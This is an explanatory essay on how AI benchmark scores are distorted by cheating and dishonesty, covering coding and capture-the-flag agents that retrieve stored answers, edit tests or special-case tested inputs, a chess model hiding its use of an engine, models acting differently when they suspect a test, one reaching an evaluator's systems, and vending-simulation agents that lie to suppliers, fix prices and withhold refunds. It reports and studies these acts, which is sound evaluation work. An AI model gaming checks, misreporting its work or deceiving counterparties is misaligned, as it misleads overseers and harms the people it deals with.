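Developers can also train a model to do well on a test that penalizes errors. If the penalty is always one point, the model may learn to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, which would be too risky in a hospital and too cautious for a historian. A more complicated metric can reward a model for withholding answers it knows.

The company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, can slightly reward a model for withholding right answers. According to Artificial Analysis, version 5.0.1 gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the hallucination rate subtracted from 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 of every 100 questions right and about 12 wrong, and declines the rest. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 out of the 21 questions it did not get right, or 57%, and the two parts give it about 10.04 index points. If it declined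 three questions that it would have answered correctly, its accuracy would fall to 76%, but its hallucination rate would fall to 12 out of 24, or 50%, and it would get 10.10 points. The gain is tiny, and there is no sign that anyone has exploited it. The benchmark's own score does not have this flaw, because it drops by a point for every right answer that a model withholds.

The small weight also limits how much the index can discourage guessing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 led the index at its release even though it answered more often when unsure and its hallucination rate had risen to 50%. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that adding a few hallucination tests is not enough while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

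Stating a different target with each question would make tuning less of a problem, since developers could do well only by teaching the model to judge its own confidence and act on it. Other shortcuts in tests of honesty, such as the surface cues in TruthfulQA, would need separate fixes. A model might also learn to decline only when a question mentions a penalty, and keep guessing with ordinary users, who rarely mention one. To catch this, testers would have to include questions that don't mention a penalty and compare how often the model gives false answers to each kind.

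## Coding and cybersecurity agents that look up or fake the answer

A language model that does not know an answer can guess or decline. An agent may also be able to use its tools to find the stored answer or interfere with the grading. An agent that keeps to the task misses the points it could have gained this way, much as a cautious model misses points from lucky guesses. Regrading the same answers was often enough to correct for guessing, but it works less well for these shortcuts, because an agent that looked up an answer might also have been able to work it out.

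### How agent benchmarks grade the result

In SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks, an agent receives a real bug report from an open-source project and has to fix the bug. The project's own tests check the fix. Cybersecurity benchmarks often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to break into a practice system and find a secret string called the flag. The grader compares the submitted string with the stored flag.

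SWE-bench runs tests on the agent's code, and capture-the-flag challenges check whether the agent submitted the right string. Neither checks how the agent got its result. Programmers have already fixed the bugs in SWE-bench, and many capture-the-flag challenges come from past competitions with published solutions. An agent that copies a fix or a flag gets the same credit as one that works it out, so it can outscore an equally skilled agent that doesn't look up solutions.

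Some agents look up the answer on the web or in the test environment. Others fake success by changing the tests or by writing a program that gives the right output only for the tested cases. Agents that take these shortcuts avoid doing the task, unlike agents that use dishonest tactics to run a simulated vending business.

An agent can take such a shortcut without breaking any rule in its instructions. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, therefore defines cheating in an evaluation by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model should have recognized the behavior as cheating. It warns that loopholes make comparisons unfair by penalizing the models that follow the intent of the instructions most closely.

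### Pass rate and solve rate on Cybench

In *Every Model Cheats* (July 2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode measured how much of a cybersecurity score involved cheating. They ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench, a benchmark of capture-the-flag problems from past competitions. Every agent could search the web.

Each model tried each challenge under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The first set did not mention cheating. The second told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag or a solution. The third listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked every run for signs of cheating, and a human reviewer settled the cases that remained in dispute. The researchers then excluded 23 runs in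 which one model quit without doing anything.

The pass rate is the share of challenges in which the agent submitted the right flag. The solve rate counts only passes with no sign of cheating.

| Instructions | Pass rate | Solve rate | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Told not to cheat | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Warned of automatic failure | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

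Without an instruction, 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, an older DeepSeek model, didn't solve any of the challenges in that condition.

Adding the warning to otherwise identical models lowered their average pass rate by about five points but raised their solve rate by about eight. A leaderboard that counted every pass would therefore rank the warned models below the unwarned ones, even though they had more clean passes.

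Eight models still cheated to pass tasks after the instructions warned against it. Models searched the web for solutions in 25 runs, down from 161, but tried to find the answer inside the test environment in 20 runs, up from 15.

Counting only clean passes also changed the order of the models. With no instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 tied for second place with 19 passes, but only 8 were clean, which put it eighth. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 20 passes and tied with GPT-5.5 on clean passes, at 15 each. Opus 4.8's results under the other instructions show that its fall in rank was mostly an effect of the counting.

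### Why discarding cheated passes understates skill

A cheated pass counts as a failure in the solve rate. That may be a reasonable penalty, but it makes the solve rate a poor estimate of skill, because the agent might have solved the challenge without cheating. In the Dreadnode study, a pass also counts as cheated if the agent searched for a solution, found nothing useful and then solved the challenge itself.

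The results for Opus 4.8 show how much the choice matters:

| Way of counting | Result for Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Count all passes | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| Count cheated passes as failures | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Leave out every run with cheating | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| New runs, told not to cheat | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| New runs, warned of automatic failure | 14 of 23 (61%) |

When told not to cheat, the model passed 20 challenges without cheating, so it had more skill than its 8 clean passes without that instruction suggested. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change a model's total by about four challenges, far less than the rise from 8 to 20. With the sterner warning, the model passed only 14. That drop of six is also larger than four, so the sterner warning may have made the model too cautious, but the model had only one attempt under each condition.

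The formula at the start assumed that a model tries the shortcut only where its skill fails. These agents often take it first. Suppose an agent can solve a share *s* of the tasks and looks up the answer on a share *q*, chosen without regard to difficulty, and that looking it up always works. Then

pass rate = *q* + (1 − *q*)·*s*

solve rate = (1 − *q*)·*s*

With *s* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.5, the pass rate is 0.80 and the solve rate is 0.30. A less skilled agent that solves half the tasks and never cheats scores 0.50 on both measures, so it ranks lower on pass rate but higher on solve rate. Discarding cheated passes can therefore reverse a ranking for reasons unrelated to skill.

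Excluding the cheated runs would give the correct result, 0.60, if agents cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks. But if they cheat mostly on hard tasks, the result is too high because the remaining tasks are too easy, as the perfect score for Opus 4.8 suggests.

Rerunning the tests with the shortcut closed avoids both problems, because the agent has to attempt the tasks it previously cheated on. The Dreadnode instructions only approximate such a rerun, because the models could still use the web. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the solve rate rose ten points because the instructions redirected effort toward real problem-solving. That rise doesn't mean the instructions made the models better at hacking, since the models may have shown skill that the cheating had hidden.

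After both instructions, the top models were mostly within a few challenges of one another. The study shows that cheating inflated the scores, but these gaps are too small to establish which of the top models is best without cheating.

Some leaderboards count a pass as a failure if the agent cheated, which at least removes the incentive to cheat. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, scores such runs as zero and requires a full record of every passing run so that others can check it.

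### Cursor's rerun of SWE-bench

Cursor sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer, which competes with the models it tested. In June 2026 it published a rerun with the shortcuts closed. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* first describes an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. In 63% of the successful runs, an auditing agent that did not know which runs had passed found signs that the model had retrieved the known repair. Most of these repairs came from the public web, and some from the project's later history, which the test environment had left in place.

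Cursor then removed that history and blocked the internet, except for sites that supply standard software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, lost less than one point. Opus 4.8's lead over Composer 2.5 grew from 12.4 points to 19.0.

Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% in the rerun. It would have scored about 32% if Cursor had only discarded the passes in which the model had retrieved the repair, instead of rerunning the tasks. Assuming the model again solved the tasks it had solved without retrieving the repair, it also solved about three quarters of those for which it had previously retrieved it.

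On SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses several programming languages, Jain reports results for 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort:

| Model and effort | Standard test | Shortcuts closed | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1st, unchanged |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low | 79.5% | 74.4% | 8th to 14th |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9th to 18th |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 74.4% | 11th to 13th |
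| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15th to 8th |

First place did not change, but Opus 4.6 went from about three points behind Composer 2.5 to more than four points ahead. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, so the open shortcuts accounted for more than half of Opus 4.8's original lead. Many of the other scores are too close together for small changes in rank to mean much.

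Opus 4.6 is not strictly a constrained model, because it didn't have to follow any rule that the others could ignore. It also cheated in 5 of its 20 passes in the uninstructed Dreadnode runs, so its small loss here doesn't show that it generally avoids shortcuts.

Cursor has an interest in this result, which its post uses to recommend benchmarks built from private code, such as the company's own CursorBench. But the rerun put Cursor's model, Composer, in last place, so the result is hard to dismiss as advertising.

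The drop may slightly overstate the effect of the shortcuts, because an agent without the internet also loses access to ordinary documentation. It may understate the effect if a model memorized some of the repairs during training. Jain also notes that agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model that the AI developer Poolside was training. Its SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it in first place, ahead of much bigger models. The team became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, and found that the agent was retrieving the reference solution. After they blocked this, they found more shortcuts. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes fixes much like Cursor's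 and warns that they may be incomplete.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Pro had become prominent because an earlier standard, SWE-bench Verified, had failed. OpenAI introduced Verified in August 2024 as a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked for broken tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recounts how OpenAI retired the benchmark in February 2026. Some of its tests rejected correct repairs over details the task never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function, and others tested for behavior the description didn't ask for. The tasks and their solutions had also been public for so long that a model might score well from memory.

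These faults can reinforce each other. An agent that writes a correct repair may fail the test because its function name differs from the one in the original repair, while an agent that copies or remembers the original uses the right name and passes. Closing the shortcut would lower the second agent's score, but the first agent would still fail despite its correct repair.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

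OpenAI had already published its GPT-5.5 score on SWE-bench Pro with a note about evidence of memorization, and Anthropic had added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with a record of its audits, its checks for leakage and a separate score on any cleaner subset of tasks. He wants the same for companies' private benchmarks, including CursorBench, whose scores outsiders can't check.

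### How METR counts cheating

METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, faced the same choice about how to count. Its main metric is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths.

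METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes running each task six times. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs that may involve cheating, and several human reviewers then decide how to score them. The standard rule is to count cheating as failure.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

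| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Leaving out the runs removed all data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the test's 228 tasks were meant to take a person 16 hours or more, so the scoring of a few tasks could change the estimate substantially.

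How cheating was counted also determined the ranking. Claude Mythos Preview had an earlier estimate of at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below it if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts GPT-5.6 Sol's lower estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

METR did not accept any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, but METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

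About five months later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Two tests that isolate the shortcut

Reading long records of an agent's actions is slow, and reviewers can miss things. Two groups have built tests in which the score itself shows when an agent took a shortcut.

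*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of ordinary coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written description. For example, the task may be to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, while the altered test requires it to reject 7. The agent's instructions are to follow the description, and to stop and report the problem if a test is wrong. An agent that follows these instructions can't pass, so any pass shows that the agent violated them.

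In the formula *S* = *s* + (1 − *s*)·*a*·*u*, rerunning a benchmark with the shortcut closed sets *a* to zero, so the score *S* equals the skill *s*. ImpossibleBench sets *s* to zero instead, so the score is *a*·*u*, the rate at which the shortcut succeeds, and an ideal agent scores zero.

Five leading models cheated on 39% to 76% of SWE-bench tasks whose tests were altered to include one wrong expected value. GPT-5 had the highest rate, but it cheated on only 2.9% of simpler, single-file tasks altered in the same way. Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote programs that treated the tested cases differently from all other cases.

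The wording of the instructions had a large effect on how often models cheated. On one set of single-file tasks, the strictest wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time. The change in wording did not significantly affect scores on the original, solvable tasks.

Hiding the tests from the agents brought cheating close to zero, but it also lowered their scores on the original tasks, because using tests to find mistakes is a legitimate part of programming. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored those scores and stopped them from cheating by editing the tests, but it didn't prevent other kinds of cheating.

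Agents can't pass an impossible task honestly, and they may behave differently when an honest solution exists, so the high rates don't mean that three quarters of GPT-5's ordinary SWE-bench passes were fake. Some passes on the impossible tasks may also have been unintentional. When the tests were hidden, most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from programs written broadly enough to handle unexpected cases.

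*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, isomorphic perturbation testing, on puzzles about trains. A model sees a list of trains with their cars and directions, and must find a rule that explains which trains go east. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A real rule would be "a train goes east if it has a red car", but a model can also answer "train 0 goes east". A grader that checks only whether the answer gives the right directions for the listed trains will accept both.

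The test gives every train and car a new name but keeps its color and other properties. Train 0 might become train 7, still with a red car and going east. The rule about red cars works on the renamed trains, but the list fails because it mentions a train that no longer exists. The researchers grade the same answer on both versions, so they don't have to run the model again or read its reasoning.

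Shortcuts appeared in the GPT-5 family and in Olmo 3, an open model, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral. The models that took shortcuts had all gone through reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker rewarded right answers. Of the 498 shortcuts, 458 came from the harder half of the puzzles, which fits the earlier point that a shortcut adds the most points where models rarely succeed honestly. More reasoning effort also produced more shortcuts. GPT-5-mini took none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

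These models differ in many ways, so the comparison alone can't show that the training caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model, rewarding one with the grader that accepts lists and the other with a grader that renames the trains first. The first copy increasingly gave answers that failed after renaming, while the second did not. The experiment covers only one kind of logic puzzle, but it shows that a model can learn a shortcut from being trained on a flawed metric, in addition to being rewarded for one it already has.

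Renaming is excellent for detecting when a model gave a list instead of a rule, but the score after renaming, like the solve rate, can understate the model's skill. The model might have found the rule if the grader had required one.

### Whether newer models cheat less

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reports results from its own capture-the-flag tests. The tests set explicit limits on what an agent may do. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time, with no clear link to capability, whereas in ImpossibleBench more capable models generally cheated more. AISI concludes that how developers train a model matters a great deal.

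Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports cheating rates over 475 runs per model, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that disrupted METR's measurement, was 12.6%. The three models that Dreadnode had also tested cheated less often in AISI's runs than in Dreadnode's runs without instructions, perhaps because AISI had stated its rules.

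AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some attempts. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model tried to reach the institute's evaluation systems from an outside service and set off a security alert. AISI reviews its records by hand and believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published capability results.

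Cawley reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (December 2026) that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat. The data come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. The tracker's score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

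*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. The improvement is therefore clearest at OpenAI and Anthropic, and doesn't extend to every recent model.

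Gray Swan's scenarios also differ from looking up a benchmark answer. In one, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using. A low rate of misbehavior in these scenarios is encouraging, but it can't replace checking whether agents retrieved their answers on SWE-bench or Cybench.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can still alter the result. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested the ability of OpenAI's Astra by asking it to play chess against a very strong program. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by itself. In all five new games, Astra played without the engine and lost. The original instructions had not defined the skill being tested, so Astra may have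 treated the engine as a permitted tool.

A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut, which it did in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same statement lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative, as they came from a few days' work. If the effect is real, Fable 5.2's capability scores may be fairly free of cheating when it detects a benchmark, but its low cheating rate there would not reliably predict how it behaves in real use.

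## AI agents running a simulated vending business

An agent that runs a simulated business can raise its score dishonestly while still doing the task, unlike a coding agent that skips the task by copying a stored repair. For example, it can tell a supplier that a competitor charges less than it does. One benchmark of this kind is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The company's May 2026 post, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, reported that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessor but earned much less. Most of the failures in the post had little to do with telling the truth, even though the drop in earnings looks like a result of honesty.

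### How the simulation works

The benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can stay coherent and manage a business successfully over a long period. The agent gets $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year to run it. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders from them by email, moves the goods from storage into the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

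Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after attracting a customer, and the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries run late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. According to its instructions, the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

Several dishonest acts can raise that balance. An agent may get a lower price from a supplier by inventing a competitor's quote. It can also save money by ignoring customers who are owed refunds or by keeping quiet about goods that a supplier forgot to charge for. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location instead of one working alone, they can also agree to keep prices high. Each agent's score is still its own balance.

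Models could earn much more through honest trading. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an estimate by the benchmark's makers that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. The best models have earned about a quarter of that.

### Results from February to September 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February with an average balance of $8,018, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model avoided refunds and coordinated prices. Andon Labs later reported that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about having paid refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

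In May, Andon Labs found in Opus 4.8 none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in the earlier models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices in some Arena games, though less often. Its balance was $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. When Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest scheme, the reason usually seemed to be the risk of punishment inside the simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had cited ethics and integrity in similar refusals.

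The next model, Claude Fable 5, went back to lying but still did badly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model lied to a supplier about having a lower competing quote. It also dismissed price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then proposed it later in the same run. It earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort, and in the Arena it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and the better-behaved Opus 4.8.

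Claude Opus 5 then raised the record to $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model invented supplier bids and broke 11 truces with rival agents, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six Arena games, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won.

In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra came first with $15,515 and had never lied. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, but was the first GPT model that the company had seen lie to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it deceived suppliers. In one run it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. In another run it multiplied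 the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows it made the number up. This avoids counting honest mistakes as lies, but it can miss lies that leave no such evidence. "Never lied" therefore means the reviewers found no statement by Astra that met this definition.

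| Model | Average balance | Published margin | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ±$1,367 | Price cartels, lies about refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ±$1,181 | Price cartels, lies about refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | $2,992 | | Some price-fixing, no deception found |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ±$2,094 | Invented bids, price cartels, almost no refunds |
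| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ±$1,074 | No lies found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | | Lies to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | | Lies to suppliers and rivals, few refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | | Lies to suppliers, refused refunds, no collusion |

These averages come from only five or six runs per model. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, far less than either model's margin of error, so these runs do not show that Opus 5 is the better trader. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is more convincing, at about $4,300, or twice the larger of their margins of error. The samples may be small partly because one simulated year with Astra costs about $810 in fees.

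The balances in the table come from the ordinary version, where no agent can collude, so refusing to collude does not explain the fall from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. The difference of about $1,900 is also smaller than Opus 5's margin, and Opus 5.5 still told lies that could lower its costs.

Conduct and profit are not closely related across the other models either. The model that placed first in September was the one with no recorded lies, while Fable 5 lied and still lost. Because the models also differ in skill, these comparisons don't show whether a given model would earn more by lying.

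### Why Opus 4.8 earned so little

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are a better comparison because Anthropic made both and has described one relevant difference in their training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 says Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other bad behavior, so it dropped the training for Opus 4.8. In Vending-Bench, Opus 4.8 did not show the earlier misconduct, but scammers fooled it more often and it negotiated worse deals.

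Opus 4.8 made large mistakes that even scrupulous honesty would not explain. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent more than $9,000 on a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, where customers nearly always choose the cheapest product, it priced Coke well above its competitors and kept the price up after sales stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

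Bargaining is harder to classify. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Some of that difference may come from invented quotes, which an honest agent can't use, and the rest from persistence or approaching more suppliers, which are both honest. Andon Labs' post doesn't separate these effects.

Another part of the loss came from a setting. Models can reason at different levels of effort before they act, and Anthropic reports results for two of them:

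| | Maximum effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |
| Gap | $7,945 | $2,184 |

Opus 4.8 nearly doubled its balance when it reasoned less. Andon Labs suspects memory was the cause. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and the system compresses text that reaches the limit, losing detail. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as it did at high effort, or as Opus 4.7 did at maximum effort, so the system compressed its text more than twice as often.

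The gap is smaller at high effort partly because Opus 4.7 did worse at that setting. Comparing each model at its better setting gives a gap of $5,150, so a poor choice of effort level accounts for about $2,800 of the original $7,945. Opus 4.8 also did badly on Blueprint-Bench 2, a robotics benchmark from the same company, where a model can't raise its score by lying to suppliers.

The title accurately describes better alignment alongside worse performance, but this is weak evidence of a trade-off between the two. Removing the business training was only one way of making the model more honest, and it probably hurt performance because the model lost skill along with bad habits. Training that rewarded only honest bargains and taught the model to recognize scams might preserve the skill. Anthropic says it is working on training that would improve business ability while keeping the model's behavior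 ethical.

### How to measure the price of honesty

To measure how much honesty lowers a model's score, researchers would need to run the same model with the present instructions and again with an added rule against making false statements, colluding or refusing valid refunds. Both versions would use the same reasoning effort and memory tools, and reviewers would check that the second version followed the rule.

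The difference in their balances could still arise because the rule deprives the agent of money it would have made by lying, or because it makes the agent worse at honest business, as a stern warning seems to have made Opus 4.8 too cautious on hacking challenges. To find out which, researchers could rerun both versions in a simulation where lying earns nothing. Suppliers would ignore any competing quote without an invoice, and the system would pay valid refunds automatically. As in the earlier reruns with a shortcut closed, only a remaining gap would suggest that the rule had harmed the agent's trading.

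Detecting a difference of $1,000 between two versions of a model would take many more runs than anyone has published. If results vary as much as they did for Opus 4.7, an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 22 runs of each version if the published margin of $1,181 is a standard deviation, or about 110 if it is a standard error. At $476 per run, comparing two versions of Opus 5.5 would cost about $21,000 to $105,000.

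Existing results give a rough idea of which lies are worth most. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds averaged about $109 per Arena game, so an agent that ignored similar complaints would gain little compared with balances of several thousand dollars. False quotes may be worth more. If Opus 5.5's lie about soda saved 35 cents a can and the model sold 3,000 cans in a year (an invented sales figure), the lie would be worth $1,050. This is an upper limit, because the supplier might have agreed to $1.00 if the agent had asked without lying.

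### A model that suspected a test

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored $9,628 and came 12th, far behind Gemini 4 Carbon at $16,484. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account of the run. Fable 5.2 suspected throughout the year that it was being tested. It recalled from the benchmark's published paper that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a fixed price sensitivity. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed and mistook customers' complaints for test questions.

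Remembering the paper is a form of leakage that would be expected to help, since a real shopkeeper has no description of what will determine sales. Fable 5.2 still placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and it paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods because it bargained weakly. It also had trouble remembering earlier events.

新智元 asks whether such a score measures the model's ability or its guesses about the examiner. If suspicion made Fable 5.2 hold back, the benchmark understates what the model could earn in a business it believed to be real. According to the outlet, Andon Labs thinks reluctance to take risks explains only part of the poor result. This seems right, because suspicion of a test does not explain a poor memory. The suspicion did have some basis, since the benchmark contains dishonest suppliers and Opus 4.8 lost thousands of dollars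 by trusting them. A sensible owner might also start with a small order from an unknown wholesaler, but would place larger ones once the first few had arrived.

Other tests leave the size of the effect unclear. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Opus 4.8, the model's behavior changed only modestly. Newer models may be more affected. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released together with Fable 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) cites these Anthropic figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and criticizes the company for not reporting the direction or size of the change in behavior.

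Researchers could try the same suppression on Vending-Bench. If Fable 5.2 then placed larger orders and earned more, caution about the test had been lowering its earnings. An easier version would change the product range, the location and the sales rules so that the simulation no longer matched the one described in the paper.

A model that suspects it is being tested is not always more careful. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were only part of the simulation. Suspicion may therefore make a model lie more or less than it would in a real shop, which could raise or lower its score.

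### Whether deception is a shortcut here

The vending agent's instructions describe an ordinary company with ordinary customers and don't give the agent permission to lie. Taken literally, they still make deception part of the skill, because the agent is told only to maximize its balance, and getting a supplier to lower its price takes some understanding of suppliers. Some people would compare a false quote to a bluff in poker, since no real person loses money, but poker players have all agreed to a game with bluffing.

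To count as a shortcut, a strategy also has to fail where people intend to use the model. False quotes would sometimes work in a real business, whereas an image classifier that relies on the background to identify cows fails when the cows are on sand. But the simulation leaves out later consequences. Suppliers can't sue, and the simulated year ends before a bad reputation has much time to do damage. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and TechRepublic notes that Opus 5 recognized this before moving toward similar schemes. In the Arena games TechRepublic describes, every complaint to management received the same automatic reply and no action followed.

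Profit from deception is therefore a shortcut if the test is meant to find an agent that a law-abiding company could employ, but part of the result if the test is meant to measure how much money an unscrupulous agent could make. The benchmark's stated purpose, successful management of a business, is consistent with either use.

One remedy is to put the missing costs into the simulation. If a lie gains *g* dollars, and the agent has a chance *q* of being caught and fined *F* dollars, the lie changes its expected balance by

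*g* − *qF*

Lying pays unless the fine *F* is greater than *g*/*q*. For the invented soda example, with *g* = $1,050 and a 10% chance of being caught (*q* = 0.1), the fine would have to exceed $10,500, which is more than Opus 5.5 earned in a year. Frequent checks would allow more realistic fines. At a 70% chance of being caught, a fine above $1,500 would be enough.

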